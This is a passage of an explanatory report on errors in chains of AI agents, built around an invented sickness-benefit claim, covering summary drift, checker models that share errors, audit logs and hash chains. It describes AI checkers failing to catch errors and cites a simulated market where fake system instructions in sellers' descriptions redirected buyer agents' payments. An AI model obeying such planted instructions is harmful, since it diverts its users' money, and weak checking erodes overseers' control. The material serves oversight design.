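It would be better to apply the rule to the original documents. Even a crude search of the doctor's letter for words like "probably" or "reassess" would have stopped this refusal. Such a search would also flag many harmless letters, which raises the separate problem of how many an official can read carefully.

### When both sides write with AI

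Models will increasingly read text written by other models rather than by people, and this may affect their judgement. In *AI–AI Bias*, published in the journal PNAS, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of consumer products, scientific papers or films. In each pair, a person had described one option and a model had described the other. The models consistently tended to choose the option described by a model.

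Laurito and colleagues put the same kind of choice to a small group of people, who preferred the model-written descriptions less strongly than the models did, so quality as people judge it doesn't seem to fully explain the models' preference. Because the experiment involved choosing between two items, it bears most directly on ranking, as when an agent sorts job applications or grant proposals. People claiming a sickness benefit, at least on paper, each have to meet a threshold and do not compete with one another. An agent could still show the same preference in a threshold decision if it rates one account of an illness as clearer or more convincing than another. Whether this happens in benefit claims is an open question.

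If the leaning is real, a claimant who asks a chatbot to write the statement gains an advantage over an equally sick one who writes it by hand. People with the tools and the confidence to do this are unlikely to be the sickest. As the practice becomes common, the advantage shrinks, but the statements also become more alike, so the office learns less from each.

Doctors use writing tools too, and if software drafts the letter from the doctor's notes, the doctor's degree of certainty can be lost before the letter reaches the office. "Probably" might be a word the software often inserts rather than the doctor's judgement, or the draft might sound moderately confident when the doctor was quite unsure. Even if B copied the letter word for word, the official would still not know what the doctor thought. The office could find out only by asking the doctor.

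### What helps

The most direct remedy is to pass the source along with the summary. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* supports this only with a conjecture that the advertisements drifted because the later agents could not check the original report.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides better evidence. Agents played 56 small text games whose rules they had to discover. Either one agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or eight agents played one round each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters based on the previous note and its own round. All six models tested learned less in the chain. When the writer of each note could also read the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Most of the loss therefore came from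 summarising summaries, and some came from the length limit.

The percentages will not transfer to the example claim, because these agents had to work the rules out for themselves, whereas the doctor's letter states its finding in one sentence. The practical advice still applies, and every agent that writes about the medical evidence should write from the letter. This would help C, A and E. It wouldn't have prevented B's error, because B had the whole file and still got it wrong in a single step. But C would have had a chance to notice the error by reading the letter, which could have limited the damage.

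This reduces privacy somewhat, because C runs at an outside company and the office had good reasons to keep the file closed to it. Sending one letter with the name removed is a reasonable compromise. It also takes attention to read what is sent, so giving the official a link to the full 300-page file will usually make no difference.

Another remedy is a form with fixed fields that requires B to enter "degree of certainty" and "date of reassessment" separately. In Zeng's results with the small model, the form was harder to fill in at first, and the first agent conveyed 80% of the facts, against 96% in ordinary prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. Over the remaining handoffs, the fixed fields lost only another 4.7 points, while unconstrained prose lost 21.8. The choice hardly mattered with the strong model, where the plain instruction did as well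 as the form and produced shorter messages.

Putting information into fields does not correct it. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway down the chain, the wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. If B enters "certain" in the field for certainty, C, A and E will reliably pass that on. Liu also found that telling the writers to keep a structured ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out or left open changed little. The main advantage of fields is that a blank one shows that information is missing. An official who sees a blank next to "date of reassessment" knows to ask about it, whereas the fluent summary gave no sign of the gap. This works only if someone thought to include the field beforehand.

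Quotations with page references are a stronger safeguard, because a conventional program can check them. B would have to support each statement with the exact words and the page they come from, and the program would reject any quotation that doesn't appear on that page. The program, rather than the model, should also pass the quotations on, since they were among the first things lost when the model relayed the library article.

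The check doesn't test whether B chose the right words. If the letter reads "the claimant probably cannot work more than ten hours a week", then "work more than ten hours a week" is an accurate quotation with a correct page number, but it means the opposite. Requiring whole sentences prevents this but leaves a larger problem, which is that B still decides which sentences to quote and may leave out the one about March. The office can avoid this problem with a one-page letter by showing the official the page, but with a thick file someone or something has to choose what to show.

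## How errors grow in a chain, and how many a checking AI removes

Even with page references and well-designed forms, B will sometimes get a summary wrong, and C and A will also make mistakes. Suppose that each of the three does its step correctly for 97% of claims, that mistakes at different steps are independent, and that no agent corrects an earlier agent's mistake. These figures, like the claim, are invented. The decision is right only if all three steps are right, and the probability of that is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91.3%. Out of 10,000 claims, about 873 end in a wrong decision, although each agent makes a mistake on only about 300.

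If each of n steps is right with probability p, the whole chain is right with probability pⁿ. A chain of ten steps, each with a 97% chance of being right, has only a 74% chance of being right.

Neither assumption holds in practice, and dropping them can raise or lower the total. The agents' errors are not independent, because a badly scanned letter or a rare illness is likely to cause errors in all three. The number of wrong decisions could range from 300, if all three agents failed on the same claims, to 900, if no two failed on the same claim. So 873 is close to the worst case, provided that each agent really is right 97% of the time.

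That condition is doubtful. The office would probably measure C's accuracy by giving it good summaries, but in the chain C gets whatever B writes. If vague summaries make C less accurate, the total can rise above 900. Some errors also belong to no single step. If B writes "ten hours" as a maximum and C reads it as a minimum, the claimant would get the wrong decision even though each agent could pass a test on its own.

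Later agents sometimes repair mistakes. C might query an odd summary, and A has the claim form, which may contradict C's assessment. Other mistakes, such as a misspelt doctor's name, make no difference. But a later agent can also spoil a correct result. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised one another's answers and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

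### Adding a checker

Agent D checks A's proposals. If D catches a share c of the wrong ones, and someone corrects everything D catches, the number of wrong decisions left among N claims is

N × (1 − pⁿ) × (1 − c).

If D catches 80%, about 175 of the 873 remain. If D tends to miss the same errors as the other agents and catches only 40%, about 524 remain. The formula leaves out false alarms, which are correct proposals that D flags as wrong. If D flagged 5% of the correct proposals, someone would have to re-examine 456 proposals unnecessarily.

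In the example claim, D could not catch 80% of the 873 wrong decisions however good it was, because it never sees the doctor's letter. B's summary is wrong in 300 of those cases, and D cannot detect this unless the summary itself looks odd. A perfect D would catch the other 573, or 66%. If D caught 80% of those 573, about 415 wrong decisions would remain.

### How the arrangement of the agents matters

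In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six sets of tasks ranged from financial analysis to planning in the game Minecraft, and every arrangement had the same limit on computing. In the "independent" teams, agents worked side by side and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In the "centralised" teams, a coordinating agent assigned parts of the task to the other agents and cross-checked their results.

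The study reported that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These factors estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more mistakes the teams made. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' reported error rate was about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. On average, single agents completed 46.6% of tasks, centralised teams 46.3% and independent teams 37.0%. After the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, the amplification factor had no significant effect on success.

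Another of their figures is more relevant to D. Teams with cross-checking, either by a coordinator or through debate between agents, had a factual error rate 22.7% lower on average than single agents. Independent teams had a rate 4.6% higher. These are net figures that include new mistakes the teams introduced, so they are not catch rates as the formula defines them. A 22.7% reduction would lower the 873 wrong decisions only to about 675, still far above 175.

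Whether a team helped depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where several agents can study different documents at once, centralised teams scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%. In the Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, centralised teams scored 28.2% and single agents 56.8%. Adding agents tended to lower performance wherever a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

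The sickness claim is closer to the planning tasks, because C needs B's summary and A needs C's assessment. The benefit office should therefore test whether a single agent reading the whole file would do better than the chain. It can't settle this from the study, because the study's tasks were different and its strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

### Checks that look at the wrong thing

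A checker may fail because it doesn't check thoroughly or because it checks something that doesn't matter. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types, using a classification called MAST. A language model did most of the labelling. Verification accounted for 23.5% of the failures: agents stopped before the task was complete (6.2%), checked incompletely or not at all (8.2%), or checked and reached the wrong verdict (9.1%). These figures don't establish whether a checker is to blame for an error that another agent made.

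The other failures came from the design of the system or from agents working at cross-purposes. Agents failed to ask for clarification in 6.8% of cases and withheld information in 0.8%. The second figure may be too low, since someone reading a record can spot an unasked question more easily than a fact that an agent never mentioned, so it offers limited reassurance about a chain that depends on summaries.

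Several of the systems failed despite having a checking agent, because the check was superficial. In one framework that writes software, the checker approved a chess program because its code compiled, although the program didn't follow the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall goal of the task, success rose by 15.6%. D's check in the example claim is superficial in the same way, because it establishes only that the proposal fits the summary, while the office's goal is to decide correctly whether a sick person can work.

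*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to investigations by AI agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification turned up in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. This gap is partly true by definition, because a run that ends with an approved wrong answer contains an incorrect check. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any clear error signal. A benefit office therefore learns little from seeing a claim go through the chain smoothly.

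*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's classification comes from systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. Agent C, however, belongs to another company and works with its own private information. Across such a boundary, failing to ask for clarification becomes a more serious problem. Agents can also fail in ways that MAST has no category for, such as never discovering that another agent has a capability the task needs.

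### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A checking AI that is accurate overall is of little use if it gets the same claims wrong as the other AIs. Two studies from 2025 measured how often language models are wrong about the same things.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, whose questions mostly had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

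Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. The study also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. This may be only because the questions that strong models still miss have the most tempting wrong answers. Even if so, the benefit office would be no better off. If a sentence in a doctor's letter is easy to misread, and B and D both misread it the same way, the claimant is still refused.

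Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at what such similarity does to a model that judges other models. They first needed a fair measure of it. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²), so a high rate of agreement proves little. The usual correction is

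(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 0 for two unrelated models and 1 for two that always agree. Goel and colleagues refined it to count whether two models chose the same wrong answer and how confident they were.

They then had nine models judge answers by 39 models to questions from a demanding test, without giving the judges an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama had scored higher than the small Qwen model, 51% to 41%, on the multiple-choice version of the test, which did have an answer key.

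Kim, Garg and colleagues explain how this happens. A judge without an answer key relies on the answer it would have given, so it approves wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers to questions it would have got wrong. Judges in their data therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. If the office saves money by using a weaker model for D than for C, it can expect D to object to some of C's correct assessments.

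Both studies used models that are now old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) suggests that the problem persists. In its test, models judged which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07.

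To see what such numbers could mean for D, suppose that D has the full file, decides every claim for itself and flags the proposal when its own answer differs. The only possible answers are to pay or to refuse, so if D and the chain are both wrong, they agree and D raises no alarm. Let e be the error rate of the chain, d that of D, and r the correlation between their errors. By the definition of correlation, the share of wrong proposals that D misses is

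d + r × √( d(1 − d)(1 − e) / e ).

In the test, the leading models were right 89% of the time on average, so D's error rate can be set at 11%. The chain's is 8.73%, as before. For 10,000 claims, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Share of wrong proposals D misses | Wrong decisions left, of 873 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 96 | 1,004 |
| 0.07 | 18% | 158 | 942 |
| 0.42 | 53% | 467 | 633 |

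D is equally accurate in all three rows, but it leaves about three times as many wrong decisions when the correlation is 0.42 as when it is 0.07. It also raises a third fewer false alarms at 0.42, so the staff who handle the alarms may well prefer the less useful checker.

The table is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether correlations from this kind of test carry over to benefit claims. The middle row also makes open-weight models look better than they should, because they were less accurate than the leading models in this test. An office that chooses a very different checker may have to accept one that makes more mistakes of its own.

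Adding more similar checkers doesn't help much. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Six leading models with a correlation of 0.44 are therefore equivalent to fewer than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly estimates that a panel of nine models provides about 2.2 independent votes. One of the panel's tasks was to say whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to how D would have to check B's summary against the doctor's letter. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second, similar set of sentences, the best member did better than the panel.

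A different type of model may also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how ordinary language models and two "decision models", a separate kind of judge, marked work against a written scheme. Both kinds tended to go wrong in the same places. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other improved the results only slightly. The study could not determine why, but possible explanations include shared training and human markers following conventions missing from the written scheme.

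If unwritten conventions are the cause, changing the model won't help. Experienced staff at the benefit office may all know that a doctor who writes "ten hours" means a maximum. The office would have to put this in the instructions of every agent that reads medical evidence.

### Agents that act for opposing parties

So far, the errors have been accidents. When the agents in a chain serve different principals, one side may profit from the other's mistakes.

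In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that offered everything the customer wanted. Agents using the strongest models came close to the best possible result when they were given the three best matches at the start. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more options. Going from three search results to a hundred reduced the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

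The agents also hardly compared offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third, so a seller could gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better meal.

Some sellers' descriptions contained invented awards, fake reviews, false warnings about competitors, or fake system instructions to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were vulnerable, and the fake instructions often redirected all of their payments to the cheating seller. Newer models may do better, but real sellers could learn from experience, which the simulated ones could not.

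The arithmetic at the start of this section uses a 3% error rate, which describes mistakes on ordinary claims. That rate does not hold when someone can learn how to cause errors. Suppose a firm that writes benefit applications for a fee discovers a phrase that leads C to find people unfit for work. The firm can use the phrase in every application, and C will be wrong far more often than 3% of the time. A checker that uses the same model to read the same text will probably make the same mistake.

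The parties may not agree on what counts as an error. An overpriced meal is a mistake by the buyer's agent but a success for the seller's. For the same reason, a benefit office shouldn't rely on C's company to check C's work if the company earns more by assessing claims quickly.

### What makes a check independent

To be useful, a checking AI must make different mistakes from the chain it checks, have access to the original evidence, and have the power to stop the decision. The office needs to measure whether the mistakes differ, because a different brand name is weak evidence that they do. It can run the chain and several checkers on a few hundred claims whose correct outcome it knows, and count how often each checker is wrong on the same claims as the chain. It should choose the checker that misses the fewest wrong proposals with a tolerable number of false alarms, even if another is more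 accurate overall.

D needs to see the doctor's letter as much as the agents that write about it do, however different its model is from theirs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a chain that went wrong because the later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had passed on any real evidence. D should probably also reach its own answer before it sees A's proposal, so that the proposal doesn't influence how D reads the letter.

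The power to stop the decision is easy to overlook because it concerns the organisation more than the model. If A may overrule D, D only gives advice. Cemri and colleagues found that giving one agent the final say in the software framework raised success by 9.4%, but that agent was a coordinator, not a checker, so the result is only loosely relevant.

Resubmission can also weaken the check. Suppose D has an 80% chance of catching a given wrong proposal on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. If A may reword the proposal and resubmit it without correcting the error, the proposal has a 49% chance of getting through within three attempts (1 − 0.8³). D's first objection should therefore go to the official, together with the doctor's letter.

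But a check with this power also does more harm when it is wrong. With a correlation of 0.07, D would hold up 942 correct decisions in 10,000, and in many of them a sick person would be waiting for money. The office could limit this harm by letting D stop only refusals, but it would then pay some claims wrongly.

### Where a program can verify the answer

Automated checks do work very well in some areas. A program can recalculate a payment, compare two dates or test whether software gives the right output. It doesn't miss errors for the same reasons a language model does, and it gives the same result every time. Checking also seems easier for language models when the answer is exact. In the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, cross-checking reduced errors most in financial analysis, by 31.4%, which they attribute to the structured numerical answers in that field.

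Ordinary programs can verify much of a benefit claim, including whether the form is complete, whether the claimant has paid enough contributions and whether the weekly amount is correct. The office should give them as many of these checks as it can. D would then have fewer questions to answer, and its remaining mistakes might be easier to find.

Programs that check work have limits even in software, where they work best. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying claims between agents, notes that tests miss bugs, so passing them is only partial proof that a program is correct. It also describes a regress. Measuring an AI judge's accuracy requires the correct answers, and if a stronger judge supplies them, that judge's accuracy must be measured too.

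The example claim depends on what a doctor meant by "probably cannot work more than ten hours a week", which no program can calculate. The office also can't learn from D, or from another model that marks D's work, whether D catches 80% or 40% of the errors. Someone at the office has to read some of the letters and decide what the right answers were.

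## What record a chain must keep

To check an old decision against the doctor's letter, a reviewer needs to know both what the letter said and how each agent interpreted it. Engineers use the word *trace* for the step-by-step record of what each agent received, produced and did. If the claimant in the invented example appeals eight months after the refusal, the result may depend on what the office decided to record in the trace long before anyone complained.

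Nian and colleagues work backward from a finished audit to what such a record needs. An auditor's verdict on an action has five parts: the action, its context, a finding on whether it complied with a stated rule, the chain of those responsible, and a guarantee that the record is intact. Each part depends on one condition, which has two measures.

| Condition | What the auditor must establish | First measure | Second measure |
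|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | Share of the run's phases that the record covers | How much of the run is missing, in steps or in time |
| Policy checkability | Whether it complied | Share of rules that the record can decide | Delay between a violation and the moment an auditor can detect it |
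| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the principal | Average length of the chain that an auditor can recover |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is intact | Strength of protection, from level 0 to level 3 | Time it takes to verify the record |

One measure per condition would be too easy to satisfy. If the benefit office logs "A called B" and "A called C" with times but no text, the first measure is 100% because every relevant action appears in the record, but the second is close to zero because nobody can see what B wrote. Similarly, a log that covers nine of ten phases scores 90% whether the missing phase lasted one step or a thousand.

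Phases matter because a successful result can hide earlier failures. Suppose D rejected A's first proposal, A reworded it, and D accepted the second version. A log that keeps only the successful attempt looks the same as one for a proposal that passed the first time. According to Nian and colleagues, existing tools rarely record retries, approvals and handoffs as separate phases. It is also hard to tell whether a missing phase never happened or the system failed to record it. Marking the start and end of each phase might help, but Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

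The chain of responsibility for B's summary runs from B to A to the head of claims, who signed A's delegation token. If the log names B and A but not the token, the auditor can't trace the chain to the head of claims, and the summary counts as an action without a complete chain.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of the ten measures reach thresholds that the deployer sets. The other three (delay, chain length and verification time) describe how much work an audit would take. The paper gives no guidance on the thresholds, so a deployer could set them low and call its system auditable. The third condition has a similar loophole. A deployer that has written no machine-checkable rules scores 100% by convention, because it has no rule that can't be checked from its record, so the score is informative only alongside the list of rules.

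### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

An auditor who checks a log against a rule may find that the system complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log cannot settle the matter. Nian and colleagues prove that if even one field needed to check the rule is missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable from that log, however many entries the log has.

One rule at the benefit office is that an official must approve every refusal. An auditor can check this because the log records approvals. A second rule is that the doctor's letter must be on the official's screen at the moment of approval. An auditor can't check this from the log, which records only the approval and its time. Even logging every mouse click wouldn't help, but the office could solve the problem by adding one field that records the text on the official's screen at approval.

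An auditor might still be able to infer what was on the approval screen from the office's records outside the log, for example if the screen always shows the same three documents and the office kept the old versions of its software. If neither the log nor anything else preserved that information, later analysis cannot recover it. The official is unlikely to remember much after eight months and several thousand claims.

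The office therefore has to think of the rule before it designs the log, and the sensible way to do this is to list the disputes it expects and the fields needed to settle each one. This won't cover everything. The result concerns rules that a program can check, and a program can't check "the summary must be faithful to the letter", although a person can if the log contains both texts. A field for the displayed text also doesn't show that the official read it.

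### One handoff, field by field

A useful record of the handoff in which B summarises the file might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Agent A | Who gave B the task |
| Receiver | Agent B | Who wrote the summary |
| Instruction | "Summarise what the claimant can do" | Whether A asked for dates or doubts |
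| Input | The file as it stood on 3 June, and the pages that B opened | Whether B read the doctor's letter |
| Output | The full summary, including "can work ten hours" | What C had to work from |
| Authority | Delegation token 5512 from the head of claims, valid until 30 June | Whether A was entitled to give B the file |
| Model version | The exact version that answered, and its settings | Which other summaries may have the same fault |
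| Parent step | Step 1, in which A splits up the claim | Where this handoff belongs in the chain |

The instruction is easy to leave out of the record because it is the same for every claim, but here it shows that whoever designed A is partly at fault for the missing March date. The list of opened pages shows whether the search never found the letter or the summary got it wrong, two failures that look the same from the outside. The record of the last handoff, from A to the official, needs one more field for the text shown on the screen.

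The parent steps join the entries into a tree, so a reviewer can follow the claim from the form to the refusal. But the tree records only which step started which. It shows that A called B and later proposed a refusal, and the reviewer has to infer that A based the refusal on four words in B's summary. Nian and colleagues mention this as a general weakness of traces, which record what each step did but not what it relied on.

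A log of events is different from a record of the evidence behind a decision. For the example claim, a log could include every step and its exact time but still give no reason for refusing a sick person money. A record of the evidence would list each finding with the sentence and page that support it, any evidence on the other side, and why the decision-maker preferred one to the other. The entry for the finding "can work ten hours" would have needed a supporting sentence from the doctor's letter, and the letter contains none. The same entry would have included any conflicting answer on the claim form.

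A is a poor choice to write this second record, because a model's later account of its own answer is unreliable. It would be better for a conventional program to store the quotations when an agent uses them, and for the official to add a reason in their own words. Writing a reason takes time, so an office might reasonably ask for one only when it refuses a claim.

### Hash chains and signatures

The office that keeps the record may be embarrassed by what is in it, so a reviewer has to know whether anyone has changed it. Hashes, the codes that reveal changes to a merchant's record in the payment protocol, can do the same for a log. In a *hash chain*, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The four-character hashes below are invented, and real ones are commonly 64 characters long.

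| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A asks B for a summary | none | 7f3a |
| 2 | B returns "can work ten hours" | 7f3a | c019 |
| 3 | A sends the summary to C | c019 | 52be |
| 4 | C returns its assessment | 52be | e7d1 |

Suppose that, after the complaint, somebody at the office wants to shift the blame to C's company.

1. They change entry 2 to "can work at most ten hours", so that C appears to have misread a correct summary.
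2. A reviewer runs the hash program over entry 2 and gets 91d6.
3. Entry 3 still contains c019 as the hash of entry 2, so the reviewer knows that someone has altered the log.
4. To hide the change, the culprit has to put 91d6 into entry 3. That changes the hash of entry 3, which no longer matches entry 4, and so on to the end of the log.

Step 4 would hardly hinder an insider who controls the whole log, because a program can recompute every hash in seconds. The chain protects the record against the office itself only if somebody else holds one of the later hashes. For example, the office could send the last hash of each day to the appeals tribunal. If someone then rewrote an old entry or cut entries off the end, the hash would no longer match the tribunal's copy.

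A *digital signature* makes forgery harder. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. Someone who breaks into the log can recompute the hashes but can't sign the result without the secret key. Nian and colleagues use a scale on which level 0 has no protection, level 1 is a log to which entries can only be added, level 2 is a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures, so that an outsider can verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. If the office holds the signing key, it can still rewrite a level 3 log and sign the new version, but a copy held by the tribunal closes this gap too.

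Neither technique shows that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If B's software wrongly logs that B opened page 4, the false entry gets a valid hash and a valid signature. An event that the system never logged leaves no break in the chain. If an office signs its log only after the complaint arrives, the signature also proves very little, because it can reveal only edits made after signing.

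### What the evidence for the framework is worth

Nian and colleagues report a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects as evidence that current systems are far from auditable. The scan produced 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements are of security, not auditability. They argue that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The link seems plausible but loose, since a program can have a dangerous flaw and still keep an excellent log. The count also deserves caution. When they ran a later version of the same scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings and then automatically classed 615 of them as probable false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately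 gives its extensions wide privileges. Their survey of earlier approaches is more direct evidence of the gap, since only two of those approaches offered any protection against tampering.

A test of Aegis suggests that keeping a good record adds little delay. Aegis is a program that stands between an agent and its tools, checks each action before it happens and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 consecutive actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than about 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to answer, so nobody at the benefit office would notice the added delay. Nian and colleagues present the 8.3 milliseconds as the delay from checking with tamper-evident records, but the components they list for the measurement do not mention signing. Signing a short text is fast, so the true figure is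 probably not much higher.

Aegis records which agent carried out an action but only part of the chain of delegation behind it, a weakness that matters more for chains than for single agents. For the example claim, it might record that B opened the file but not on whose authority. The group also built all the tools it used to gather its evidence and has not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system with them. The group tested only open-source software, so its results don't cover what a bank or a ministry already records internally.

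### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

If every supplier names its fields differently, an auditor following a claim from A to C has to translate between logs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the data that programs report about themselves. Its basic unit is the *span*, which records the start and end of one operation and a reference to its parent operation. That reference corresponds to the parent step in the table above.

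OpenTelemetry has extended this vocabulary to AI agents. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, lists operations for creating and calling an agent, running a workflow, planning and using a tool. Other conventions cover calls through MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools, and there is a standard way to attach a score from a separate evaluation. The conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026 and were still in development on 21 August, without an official release. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, a company that sells monitoring software, but acknowledges these limits.

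The version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* from before the move has fields for most of the handoff record. They include the agent's identifier and version, the data source it used, and both the model the caller requested and the model that answered, which can differ. The provider field may name a company other than the one whose model answered.

The main problem for an auditor is that the instructions, input messages and output messages are all "opt-in", so a system records them only if somebody switches them on. OpenTelemetry has a good reason for this, since the messages are "likely to contain sensitive information". But an office that keeps the default settings gets a record of which agent ran, for how long and at what cost, without the words "can work ten hours". The fields for calling an agent also don't cover the authority under which it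 acted or what a human approver saw, so the office would have to add these itself.

### Random outputs, retired models and split records

Investigators need a record of what B wrote at the time, because they can't rely on a rerun to reproduce it. An ordinary program will often repeat its mistake when run again, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so B might summarise the same letter correctly the next time. Some models accept a *seed*, a number that fixes the starting point of the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes its effect only as making the same result "more likely".

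Reruns can still show how often B makes the same error. If B drops the word "probably" in 90 out of 100 attempts, the office has a systematic fault and should look at its other refusals. If B drops it twice, the claimant was unlucky. The office can run this test only while the model is available, and providers regularly withdraw old models. After that, an auditor can use the recorded model version to identify the model but not to run it. To keep access, the office could use a model whose files it keeps itself, or get a contractual promise of access for as long as claimants can appeal. It could also rerun a sample of claims before each withdrawal and store the results, though it would have to guess which claims will be disputed.

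C's company will hold some of the record. The office knows what A sent to C and what C returned, but the company has C's instructions and any searches it made. An auditor can join the two logs if both contain the same claim number, and OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP provide for passing such an identifier between systems. But a shared identifier doesn't oblige the company to open its log. Nian and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how several parties, each with part of a trace, could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole. Until someone solves it, the office should agree a contract before sending the first summary, setting out what C must record and who may see that record.

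If there are no logs, a hidden statistical pattern in each agent's wording can help identify which agent wrote what, but nothing else. The office must have installed this method beforehand. In tests with groups of four to six agents, such a method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent.

### Storage and privacy

Storage is a fairly small problem for the benefit office. A 300-page file is about one megabyte as plain text, so 10,000 files need about ten gigabytes, less than a cheap phone can store. Scanned pages need far more, but the office has to keep those anyway. It can store each document once and refer to it by its hash in every handoff, which also shows whether B, C and the official had the same version. A trading firm or an online shop, whose agents may take millions of actions a day, would have to be more selective.

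Privacy is the harder constraint, because a complete trace copies a sick person's medical details into a system that engineers, auditors and suppliers may all want to open. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues mention redaction, encryption and restricted access as possible answers but don't establish which of them leaves enough information for a proper audit. Some laws also require minimum logs for certain systems, so an office can't always choose the smallest record.

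Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the usual practice is to keep personal text in a separate store and put only its hash into the chain. The office can then delete the text, and the chain still verifies. A hash alone may not protect a short, predictable text. Anyone who suspects that a summary read "can work ten hours" can compute the hash of those words and compare it with the one in the chain. Adding a secret random number to the text before hashing prevents this, and the office then deletes the number along with the text. After that, nobody can check the decision, so the deletion date should fall after the last date for an appeal.

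### A precedent from the stock market

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour in the flash crash. Much of the trading was between computer programs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and its counterpart for futures had to piece together what the programs did from records that many exchanges and firms held separately. Their staff published a reconstruction on 30 September, almost five months later.

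The 2010 report described a chain of automated decisions. One firm's program was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace that depended on the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. In 2015 the US authorities accused a trader in London of contributing to the crash with large orders that he never meant to fill, an explanation that the report did not contain.

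Later in May 2010, the SEC proposed a single record of all orders and trades in US shares and options, which would follow each order from its placement to its execution or cancellation. It adopted the rule for this *Consolidated Audit Trail* (CAT) in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016. According to the SEC (2026), the CAT is now in place and has replaced older systems. Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* reports that the SEC estimated in 2016 that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year, but that it cost more than $248 million in 2025, mainly because markets now produce far more orders and messages.

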